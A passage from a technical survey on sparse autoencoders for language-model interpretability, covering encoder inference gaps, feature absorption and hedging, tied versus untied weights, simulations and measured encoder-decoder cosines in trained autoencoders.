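The assumption that *K* is at least 2 is essential. The three directions at 120 degrees, from the first section, allow perfect one-step encoding when only one feature is present. But if feature 1 is present at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.5, each lowers the other's reading by half its own strength, so the encoder reads 0.75 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Exact sparse inference with non-negative strengths returns the correct values, 1 and 0.5. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls these two errors feature shrinking and feature vanishing. It proves that when overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons like this one, an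 SAE that reads each feature along the feature's own direction minimizes the training loss it studies. A trained SAE can therefore compute the wrong strengths even when all its directions are correct.

The theorem is a worst-case result, as O'Neill and colleagues note. It establishes that a one-step encoder must fail on some codes, but not how often or by how much. Earlier work gives conditions under which one step is nearly enough. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) shows that the first step of an iterative algorithm finds the correct set of active latents if the decoder directions overlap little enough. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) shows that one-step encoders approximately recover the true code when overlaps are small and the biases are suitable, and that recovery is better when fewer features are present.

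If *K* features are present at strength 1 and no overlap exceeds *μ* in size, an active feature's reading is at least 1 − (*K* − 1)*μ* and an absent feature's is at most *Kμ*. The active features therefore always have the higher readings if *μ* is below 1/(2*K* − 1), which is 0.2 for three active features and about 0.008 for 60. This bound is pessimistic because positive and negative interference partly cancel in practice. Even an encoder that identifies the right latents can get their strengths wrong by up to (*K* − 1)*μ*.

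### How large the gap is in experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data, where the true code is known. Most of their experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time. They matched each true feature to one latent and averaged the correlations between the true and inferred strengths, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. They compared a standard SAE with three alternatives: sparse coding, an SAE whose encoder they replaced with optimization at test time, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with at least one extra hidden layer.

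When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 present at a time. When they fixed the decoder to the true feature directions, the MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimization at test time scored highest. In both experiments, only the encoder could introduce errors.

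When the methods also had to learn the decoder, optimization at test time lost its advantage and scored about the same as the SAE whose decoder it used. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher. It runs inference during training, so it had also learned better directions. The data may exaggerate this lead, because the strengths came from a normal distribution and about half were negative. With the ReLU that the proof assumes, SAEs and MLPs cannot output negative strengths, but the tested version of sparse coding can.

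Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, avoided this complication by using only positive strengths, and worked at a more realistic size. They generated 768-dimensional activations with 60 features present on average, trained SAEs on them, and then recomputed the code for each input with the trained decoder fixed. Their recovery score is again an average correlation with the true strengths.

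| SAE | True features | Cosine between learned and true directions | Recovery, SAE encoder | Recovery, optimized code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With 3,072 features, both SAEs had learned nearly the right directions, and the encoder caused most of the remaining error. For the ReLU SAE, better inference raised the share of activation variance its reconstruction explained from 66% to 89%, with slightly fewer active latents. In the last row, the decoder directions were mostly wrong, and optimizing the code didn't help.

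This also explains results that seem to contradict it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that replacing an SAE's encoder with per-input optimization on the same decoder made no meaningful difference, and concluded that the decoder was the main problem. Their SAEs had learned directions far from the true ones. Given the true directions, the same optimization scored at least 0.95 with up to 10,000 features, so a solution existed. More training data didn't close the gap between SAEs and sparse coding. In a test with 100 features, sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 with 1,000 training examples, while SAEs scored lower at every training set size.

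Evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows the true code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared sparse coding with a TopK SAE on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B by training classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding and 94.6% with the SAE, but classifiers trained on the raw activations reached 95.6%. Sparse coding learned its own decoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much of the difference is due to the encoder.

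O'Neill and colleagues trained a standard SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder and a form of sparse coding on GPT-2 Small, and had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each. They scored each description by how well it predicted whether the latent would fire on new text. The median score was 0.83 with the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. Better inference therefore came with clearer latents for the MLP encoder but not for sparse coding, although O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned sparse coding well. Bricken and colleagues had kept their encoder simple because they were concerned that a stronger one might find features the model itself cannot use. A high description score doesn't show whether the model can use a feature.

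### Correct directions and good reconstruction do not guarantee correct strengths

An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right code, although researchers usually judge SAEs by reconstruction and assume otherwise. In the three-direction example, the input (3, 1) equals both 3d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁ + 1.41d₃. Both codes use two latents, so neither reconstruction error nor the number of active latents can distinguish them. Minimizing the L1 penalty selects the second, whose total is 3.41 rather than 4. If the model had produced this activation from features 1 and 2, exact sparse inference would return the wrong code, because "exact" means only that it finds the best code under the stated objective.

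Nelson and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity can occur. For some decoders, any sufficiently sparse, continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs inputs equally accurately but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of them. An SAE could therefore learn the same decoder in every training run and still assign different codes. To limit this ambiguity, the researchers assume a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, required only for the sets of latents that the SAE actually activates, taken two sets at a time. They prove that the codes are then nearly unique if the activations are also varied enough.

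*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, shows that firing strengths can be wrong even when the decoder is correct and the reconstruction is perfect. The upper bound on this error depends on how much the decoder directions overlap and how sparse the code is. The lower bound comes from instability when the encoder and the decoder act in turn.

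Instability and error are directly connected when the decoder is correct and there is no noise. The activation is then the decoded true code, so the encoder's error is the distance that code moves when we decode it and encode the result. The fitted ReLU encoder from the example returns the code (1, 0, 0) unchanged but has a large error on (2, 0, 0), which decodes to (2, 0) and then encodes to (2, 0, 2.41). Latent 3 grows again in a second round, which gives (2, 0, 10.66).

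The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss that rewards latent self-consistency, and leaves the SAE's architecture unchanged. On synthetic and real datasets, it consistently improved the recovery of the true latents and the quality of the representations. But self-consistency does not guarantee a correct code. In the three-direction example, an encoder that always returns (x₁, x₂, 0) reconstructs every input perfectly and is fully self-consistent, although it never uses latent 3.

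### Which differences would survive exact inference

An input-side reading interprets a latent by the inputs that make it fire, while an output-side reading interprets it by what its decoder direction changes in the model's later computation or output. The amortization gap can make the two readings disagree because the encoder's activations differ from those of exact inference. In the three-direction example, latent 3 writes equal amounts of both coordinates, and under exact inference it fires only when both are present. With the fitted ReLU encoder, it fires at 2.41 on (1, 1) but at 21.7 on (10, 0). Someone who looked at the inputs that make it fire most strongly could conclude that it represents the first coordinate. Exact inference would remove this disagreement without changing the decoder.

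Latent 1 would still have two different descriptions, because it writes the first coordinate but fires on the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds the second. It is therefore inactive on (3, 3). This inactivity is part of the exact code and resembles absorption, which the next section derives from the sparsity penalty. A better encoder cannot make latent 1's firing match the first coordinate unless the objective or the decoder also changes.

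This suggests measuring the encoder's contribution in a trained SAE by holding the decoder fixed, recomputing the codes by optimization, and checking how much of the disagreement between the two readings remains. This check would miss any harm the encoder did to the decoder during training, when the decoder learns from the encoder's codes. Choi and colleagues suspect that poor codes lead to poor decoder directions. When they used exact inference throughout training, along with two other changes to the method, they recovered nearly all directions and strengths in 16 synthetic settings, including those where standard SAEs failed. Some of the apparent decoder errors in a trained SAE may therefore have been caused by the encoder.

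Exact inference also leaves out the rest of the language model, because its objective contains only the activation, the decoder directions and the penalty. For example, the apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined could keep both of its descriptions even if every firing strength were exact.

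## Proof and simulations: how a sparsity penalty causes absorption, and what tied weights change

In the previous section's three-direction example, the latent that writes the first coordinate does not fire on (3, 3), because another latent already accounts for the whole input. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and called it feature absorption. One latent fired on tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead and also wrote the "starts with S" direction.

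Every "short" token starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. Chanin and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption whenever features form such a hierarchy. This is a second explanation for why encoder and decoder directions differ, and it applies even when the features are perpendicular and don't interfere.

### The proof

Let the perpendicular unit vectors *u* and *v* be the directions of the parent and child features. Each feature has strength 1 when present. The child never occurs without the parent, so the only possible inputs are *u*, *u* + *v* and zero. Chanin and colleagues consider a ReLU SAE without biases, whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1.

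| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | u − δv | u |
| Child latent | v | v + δu |

At δ = 0, each latent matches its feature. At δ = 1, absorption is complete, and the SAE responds to the two non-zero inputs as follows.

| Input | Parent latent fires at | Child latent fires at | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | u |
| u + v | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)u + v + δu = u + v |

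The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, because the child latent writes exactly the part of *u* that the parent latent leaves out. But the firing strengths on *u* + *v* add up to 2 − δ. If *p*₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and *p*₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone, the expected L1 total is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ grows. For example, with *p*₁₁ = 0.05 and *p*₁₀ = 0.20, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

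Some of this saving comes from the child's decoder vector, which grows to a length of √(1 + δ²). With the usual length-1 decoder vectors, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector, and the expected L1 total becomes

p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

This also falls as δ grows, but only to 0.271. Full absorption is therefore still favored, though the reduction is a bit less than 60% of the original.

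For both latents, the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions is 1/√(1 + δ²). It is 1 at δ = 0, 0.89 at δ = 0.5 and 0.71 at δ = 1.

The proof compares only the weights in this one family, but when decoder vectors have length 1, no weights outside the family can reconstruct these inputs with a lower L1 total. A sum of such vectors, each multiplied by a firing strength, can't be longer than the total of the firing strengths. Reconstructing *u* therefore takes an L1 total of at least 1, and reconstructing *u* + *v* takes at least √2, the length of *u* + *v*. Full absorption reaches both minimums, but the proof doesn't establish that training will find it.

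An L0 penalty falls only when absorption is complete, because two latents fire on *u* + *v* at any δ below 1 and only one fires at δ = 1. An L1 penalty falls with every increase in δ, so gradient descent can move towards absorption gradually.

### Absorption distorts opposite halves of the two latents

The parent latent has the right decoder direction but the wrong encoder direction, so it does not activate on "short". The child latent has the right encoder direction, but its decoder direction mixes both features. Neither direction is therefore reliable for both latents, and Nanda's view that the decoder direction is closer to the feature holds only for the parent.

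The encoder-decoder cosine doesn't reveal which latent is which, since it is the same for both. Costa and Tolooshams's test, which looks for a dot product near zero between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, doesn't detect absorption either. Here,

(u − δv) · (v + δu) = δ − δ = 0

so an SAE with absorption passes at any δ.

At δ = 1, the decoder directions are *u* and, after scaling to length 1, (*u* + *v*)/√2. They overlap by 0.71, and the encoder directions are the exact detectors for two features with that overlap. If a model really had two such features, "short" and "any other word that starts with S", which never occur together, its activations could be the same as in the proof, and the SAE would be correct. Deciding that a latent has absorbed a feature therefore requires, in addition to the weights, independent evidence that "starts with S" is one feature,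 or inputs on which the two features vary separately.

### Simulations with known features

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a companion blog post, tested whether training produces these weights. The simulation had four perpendicular features, each with strength 1, in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty was trained on 100 million activations.

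When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature, with correct encoder and decoder directions. In the next simulation, feature 1 still occurred on 5% of inputs, but only together with feature 0, which gives the same probabilities as the numerical example above. The SAE then learned the absorption pattern for these two features, while the latents for the other two stayed correct.

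The table gives the firing strengths for this simulation and three variants. The values for varying strength come from Chanin and colleagues, and the others come from the post.

| Simulation | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child only with parent | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
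| | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child with parent 95% of the time, weaker penalty | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Child with parent 95% of the time, stronger penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the first simulation, the child latent fires at 1.42, close to the √2 that full absorption predicts for decoder vectors of length 1.

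If the parent's strength varies, a single latent can no longer write both features correctly on every input. Instead, the child latent writes a fixed amount of the parent direction and the parent latent adds the rest, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In the table, the child latent fires at 1.27, so to write 1 unit of *v*, its decoder vector of length 1 must also write about 0.78 of *u*. The parent latent should then fire at the parent's strength minus 0.78, which gives 0.22 and 0.12, as in the table, and nothing when the parent's strength is 0.75. When the parent feature has strength 1, its latent therefore fires at 1.00 without the child feature and at 0.22 with it.

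**Imperfect co-occurrence.** In the third and fourth simulations, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent. Absorption now has a cost, because the child latent writes some of the parent direction when the parent is absent. Within the proof's family, if the child occurs alone with probability *p*₀₁, absorption changes the expected loss by

p₀₁δ² − λp₁₁δ

The best δ is λ*p*₁₁/(2*p*₀₁), capped at 1. A stronger penalty should therefore produce more absorption, and it did in the post. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 lowered the parent latent's strength on inputs with both features from 0.61 to 0.

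With the stronger penalty, the child latent's encoder also contained some of the parent direction, which the post could not explain. This may be because the latent needs to fire at different strengths on *u* + *v* and on *v* alone. Its decoder direction is now close to (*u* + *v*)/√2, so the best strength for reconstructing *u* + *v* is 1.41, but for *v* alone it is only 0.71. To produce both strengths, the encoder needs a component of about 0.7 along *u* and a negative bias that keeps the latent silent on *u* alone. So the child's encoder stays undistorted only when the hierarchy is strict, and even the adjusted latent reconstructs *v* badly, as roughly 0.5*u* + 0.5*v*.

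The post also placed ten features in nine dimensions, which forced them to overlap, with overlaps of about 0.1 in size. The same absorption pattern appeared, and the parent latent's encoder also tilted to reduce interference from the eight unrelated features. Absorption and interference can therefore both contribute to the gap between a single latent's encoder and decoder directions.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of inputs, an average of *k* per input. They used 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. An average of 2.14 features were therefore present per input, but the text gives *k* as 2. (A figure caption gives 12, which would barely limit the SAE.) Full absorption reduces the average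 number of active latents needed to 1.9, which shows why it helps even without an L1 penalty. However, the simulation can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of a *k* that is too small, because an SAE with too few active latents can mix correlated features even without a hierarchy, as an earlier section described.

Absorption doesn't require a hierarchy if the SAE has spare latents. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* had already examined the argument that one latent for a common combination of features can have a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. In *Broken Latents* (2024), chanind and Till trained an untied SAE with eight latents on four independent features. It learned an extra latent for features 0 and 1 together, which replaced their own latents when both were present. This again reduces the sparsity penalty from 2 to √2. With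 a hierarchy, the SAE doesn't need an extra latent, because the child's latent can serve as the combination latent.

### What tied weights prevent

In the proof, the parent latent has to write *u* when the input is *u* but not fire when the input is *u* + *v*. A tied latent that fires independently of the other latents cannot do this. If it writes along *u*, it also reads along *u*, so its reading is 1 on both inputs, and no bias or threshold can make it fire on only one of them.

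A tied SAE could still tilt the parent's vector slightly, and the penalty would reward that. Suppose that the parent latent's vector points along *u* − δ*v*, and the child's along *v*. For small δ, the L1 total on *u* + *v* falls by about δ, as before. But the parent latent now also writes in the tilted direction, which causes a squared error of about δ² on *u* and 2δ² on *u* + *v*. The expected loss changes by about

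(p₁₀ + 2p₁₁)δ² − λp₁₁δ

With the probabilities above, the best tilt is λ/12, which is less than 0.001 for λ = 0.01. In the untied SAE, the same saving did not increase reconstruction error, so δ could rise to 1.

In the simulations, the post's SAE with tied weights also learned the correct directions for all four features despite the hierarchy. It did the same for the ten overlapping features, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero. For example, if two features overlap by 0.1 and both have strength 1, tied latents with the correct directions each have an activation of 1.1 instead of 1. Untied encoder directions could correct these activations.

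The argument for tying assumes that latents fire independently, as they do in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so it doesn't hold for TopK. Suppose a tied TopK SAE has *k* = 1 and the two vectors *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2. On *u*, the readings are 1 and 0.71, so only the parent latent fires. On *u* + *v*, they are 1 and 1.41, so only the child latent fires. Competition between the latents keeps the parent off here, as the encoder's tilt did before. Both reconstructions are perfect and absorption is complete, yet both latents have an encoder-decoder cosine of 1, so a cosine of 1 doesn't rule out absorption.

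### Tied SAEs with too few latents

The number of latents also matters. In *Broken Latents*, tied SAEs with more latents than features learned one latent per feature and the rest died, even when the features formed a hierarchy. With fewer latents than features, they failed.

That experiment used 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and a tied SAE with five latents. When the features were independent, both this SAE and an untied one learned features 4 to 8, the five that contributed most to reconstruction. Then chanind and Till made feature 12 present whenever feature 5 or 7 was. The tied latents for features 5 and 7 now each contained some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other latent's feature. The negative part probably keeps the SAE from adding too much of feature 12 to its reconstruction when both latents fire.

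These latents were still perpendicular to one another, so a penalty on overlapping latents would not have helped. The problem did show up in histograms of firing strength, which had several peaks because the mixed latents fired strongly when their main feature was present and weakly when only feature 12 was. An extra loss term that discouraged weak firing restored the correct directions in this simulation. In a variant where the parent was feature 6, one of the five features the SAE would normally represent, the term removed the mixing from the other latents, but the SAE no longer represented feature 6.

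Language models probably have far more features than any SAE has latents, so this failure is the relevant one. When chanind and Till trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they still found absorption or something similar, though they describe this only in words. They also struggled to make the extra loss term work on these SAEs, and suspect that the peaks in real histograms overlap. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers occasionally tie the encoder and decoder weights but more often train them separately.

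The post on absorption suggests two compromises. One is to add a loss term that encourages the encoder and decoder directions to be similar without forcing them to match. The other is to train a tied SAE first and then fine-tune its encoder separately. Either could recover some of the accuracy that tying loses, but the untied encoder could also tilt away from the decoder again.

### Does untying separate features or cause absorption?

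In the comments on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, readers disagreed about what the case for untied weights had shown. One commenter called untied weights a "weird hack", but pointed out that SAEs on real models are much less sparse without them, and that the latents they produce are mostly interpretable and useful. The reply was that sparsity gained through absorption isn't worth having, because some features, such as "noun", may be present on many inputs, and an SAE that hides this would misrepresent the model.

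Another commenter quoted Bricken et al. and Nanda, who had argued that separate encoder directions help to distinguish similar features. The reply was that absorption would also make the encoder and decoder differ, so the difference alone doesn't show that untying them helps. This is right, and the equivalence between absorption and overlap strengthens the point, because the two explanations can predict exactly the same weights.

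The reply also asked for a known firing pattern where an untied SAE finds better directions than a tied one. Nobody in the exchange had a specific example, but the theory of interference supplies one. Suppose that two features in a plane overlap by 0.6, vary in strength and sometimes occur together. An untied SAE can give each latent the correct decoder direction and correct the interference in its encoder. A tied ReLU SAE with two latents can reconstruct these inputs perfectly only if

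WWᵀ = I

where the columns of *W* are its two vectors and *I* is the identity matrix. This requires perpendicular vectors, so at least one latent must miss its feature. With a small sparsity penalty, reconstruction dominates the loss, and the tied SAE will learn the wrong directions.

*Broken Latents* describes this tendency as a bias towards perpendicular latents, since a tied SAE can reduce interference only by making its latents more perpendicular. The bias helped in the post's simulations because the true features were perpendicular or nearly so. It would be harmful with closely related features, such as the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Whether untying helps therefore depends on how much the model's features actually overlap, which the simulations set by assumption.

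A commenter who teaches with such simulations made the related objection that toy models often have so much symmetry and so little complexity that untying the weights brings no benefit. This makes tying look like a solution to many problems. The commenter still wanted more work of this kind, because absorption is easier to study when the true features are known.

Others suggested keeping untied weights and looking for absorption afterwards, for example by comparing the inputs with the highest readings along a latent's encoder direction with those along its decoder direction. This works for the parent latent in the proof, because *u* + *v* has a reading of 1 along its decoder direction but does not activate the latent. But two correctly learned, overlapping features can produce the same discrepancy, so the comparison can only identify candidates. Chanin and colleagues also suggest using the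 asymmetry between the two directions to detect absorption, and caution that it may have other causes.

### Feature hedging

When an SAE has too few latents to write every feature separately, a latent can combine the feature it represents with a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this hedging. It happens because writing the average combination reduces the SAE's reconstruction error.

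The earlier single-latent simulation had two independent features. The latent learned one, and the constant offset *c* represented the other at a strength of 0.2, equal to the fraction of inputs on which it occurred. In a hierarchical version, the parent was present on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The latent's encoder and decoder directions now both mixed in the child, each with a cosine to the child about a quarter as large as its cosine to the parent.

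We can roughly reproduce this figure. For a tied latent without biases or a penalty, the best direction maximizes the average squared component of the inputs along it. For these probabilities, this direction lies along *u* + 0.24*v*.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case, because the child never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the child sometimes occurs without the parent, mixing it in does make the latent fire more often, and hedging appeared with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty again made no difference. Adding a second latent removed the mixing for both positive and negative correlation, but in a strict hierarchy it leads to absorption.

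| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the features | One never occurs without the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One feature has none |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Effect of a wider SAE | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Child's component in the parent latent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
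| Encoder-decoder cosine | Falls | Stays near 1 |

The last row matters most for interpretation. A hedged latent's encoder and decoder directions can be nearly identical and wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

To measure hedging in language models, *Feature Hedging* added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. The measure is how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the same figure for random directions. The measure uses the decoder because absorption of a new child feature would change the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

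Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew, but never to zero. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS files, which style web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links and elsewhere.

Reducing absorption can make hedging worse. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that include the smaller ones. This discourages absorption, because if a general latent in the smallest group fails to fire, that group has no child latents to supply the missing feature. But the smallest group is effectively a narrow SAE, so it suffers from hedging.

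*Feature Hedging* tried to cancel absorption against hedging by adjusting the weight on each group's loss. In a simulation with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly correct latents. When the children's frequencies differed, no single weight worked for all three, and one child remained slightly absorbed while another remained slightly hedged. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group improved several benchmark scores over both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs.

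### Larger simulations

How informative four-feature simulations are depends partly on scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the usual simulations too small and unrealistic for comparing SAE designs. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 hierarchies, each with up to three levels below its top feature. Others are correlated without a hierarchy. The standard test uses only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs on language models to also have fewer latents than features.

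The benchmark scores a latent's encoder by whether the latent fires when its feature is present, and its decoder by how closely the decoder direction matches the feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite relatively poor reconstruction, but no design scored perfectly. Several results match earlier findings on language models, including the trade-off between latents that fire too often and latents that miss cases. This is some evidence that results from large simulations carry over to real models. But the benchmark's features are linear by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat it as a minimum test. An SAE is unlikely to succeed on a real model if it fails the benchmark, and may still fail there even if it passes.

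One design in the benchmark, the Matching Pursuit SAE, has no separate encoder. It selects latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with what remains of the input, then subtracts that latent's contribution. Each latent therefore reads and writes along the same direction, but the search can still account for interference. These SAEs reconstructed the input well without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs exploit noise from superposition, and that more flexible encoding can easily overfit.

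By contrast, Choi and colleagues achieved near-complete recovery with exact inference and two other changes. Matching Pursuit is a greedy search rather than exact inference, and the benchmark gives it only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Either difference could matter. Still, giving each latent a single direction and using a better search was not enough to make those directions match the features.

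## Weight measurements: how far apart the two directions are in trained autoencoders

Interference and absorption can both make a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, but we can't learn from simulations how much they differ in SAEs for real models. We have to measure that from the weights of trained SAEs. We can calculate a latent's encoder-decoder cosine from its two vectors alone, without text or model activations, but few figures have been published, and they come from SAEs that differ in almost every respect.

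### Published cosines

In 2023, Nanda measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions in an SAE for gelu-1l, a one-layer language model. The median was 0.5. The distribution seemed to have two peaks, a large one near 0.5 and another near 0.75, and he could not explain why. Cosines between random directions in this 2,048-dimensional space average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.022, so the two directions were strongly related but far from equal. Nanda took this as evidence against tying the encoder and decoder weights.

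| Model | Activations | SAE | Encoder-decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| gelu-1l | 2,048 neurons of its only layer | ReLU with an L1 penalty, 16,384 latents | Median 0.5, without very rare latents |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Embeddings of computer science abstracts | TopK with *k* = 64, 9,216 latents | Mean 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Across layers | Gemma Scope, JumpReLU | Layer means of about 0.8, but about 0.55 in early layers |
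| Llama-3.1-8B | Across layers | Llama Scope, TopK | Layer means well below Gemma's |

The second row comes from *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which applied SAEs to a model that turns a whole text into one vector. The last two rows come from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* and describe two public collections of SAEs. Small samples of Gemma Scope latents for the smaller Gemma-2-2B give similar averages, between 0.72 and 0.76 at layers 10 and 20. Individual latents in these samples range from 0.48 to 0.92.

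Averages like these depend on which latents they include. Nanda left out the very rare latents, which made up about 60% of his SAE. A commenter on his post plotted the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors and found that the values for the rare latents were broadly spread around zero. The commenter suspected that these latents were on their way to never firing. When such a latent does fire, the sparsity penalty dominates the update to its encoder, while the update to its decoder mostly keeps the latent from disturbing useful ones. Neither update would align the two directions, so a large group of such latents can lower an SAE's average cosine without any interference or absorption.

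Nanda also reported a bug in his code that failed to keep the decoder vectors at length 1. The bug could have affected the directions because it changes the effect of the L1 penalty during training, even though cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

### A dot product of 1 does not fix the angle

*Aligned Training* (2026) uses the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors as a quality score and treats latents with a score of 1 as the good ones. It then proposes an SAE in which every latent has a score of exactly 1. Training adjusts a free vector for each latent, and the encoder vector is the projection of this free vector onto the set of vectors whose dot product with the decoder vector is 1. If the decoder vector *d* has length 1, the result always has the form

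e = d + r

where *r* is perpendicular to *d*. The encoder-decoder cosine is then

cos(e, d) = 1/√(1 + ‖r‖²)

which can be anything from just above 0 to 1. Both latents in the toy SAE from the first section have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The constraint therefore rules out latents with unrelated directions, like the rare ones in Nanda's SAE, but leaves the encoder free to tilt as far as training takes it.

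We can rescale any encoder vector into this form if its dot product with the decoder direction is positive, so explaining why the two directions differ means explaining where *r* points. At a cosine of 0.8, *r* is 0.75 times as long as *d*. At 0.5 it is 1.73 times as long, so the part of the encoder vector orthogonal to the decoder direction is larger than the part along it.

### Whether interference could be large enough

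The formula for *n* perpendicular neighbours, √(1 − *n*·*c*²), can match every average in the table, because none of the measurements determines *n* and *c* separately. We can still check whether the neighbours it requires are plausible.

If a latent has a single neighbour, an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.8 requires an overlap of 0.60 between the two latents' decoder directions, a cosine of 0.57 requires 0.82, and a cosine of 0.5 requires 0.87. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the highest cosine between each latent's decoder direction and any other in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The values were well above those for random vectors, but few were extremely high. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, and those that still fired were atypical. Near-duplicates are therefore too rare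 to produce the average gap, but many latents could still have one neighbour at around 0.6 or many weaker ones.

Another commenter on Nanda's post compared the decoder directions of all the latents in his SAE that were not very rare and found that the cosine between two of them had a variance of 0.002, four times what random directions would give. The typical overlap is therefore about 0.045. At that level, a latent would need 375 perpendicular neighbours for its encoder and decoder directions to have a cosine of 0.5. The SAE has roughly 6,500 such latents, but the formula can't apply to all of them together, because their squared overlaps add up to about 13 and perpendicular neighbours can contribute at most 1. The formula can only describe a subset whose interference the encoder has to cancel, and the summary figures don't identify that subset.

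The latents that fire together on one input don't seem to be enough to explain the gap between the encoder and decoder directions. In the embedding SAE, each latent fires alongside 63 others. If their directions were random in the 1,536-dimensional space, cancelling interference from all 63 would lower the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions only to 0.98. Reaching 0.57 would take more than 1,000 random directions. Latents that fire together may overlap much more than random ones, though, since an abstract about one topic probably activates several related latents. The encoder direction also has to work for every input, with a different set of other latents active each time. Interference could plausibly account for the whole gap, but these numbers are equally consistent with it accounting for half.

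### Why a correlation with neighbour similarity does not settle the cause

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* contains the best-known evidence for interference in trained weights, a scatter plot of each latent's encoder-decoder cosine and its highest similarity to any other latent. Latents with closer neighbours tended to have lower cosines, which the paper attributes to the encoder having to distinguish similar features. But the paper calls the correlation slight and does not report how much of the variation in the cosine the nearest neighbour explains.

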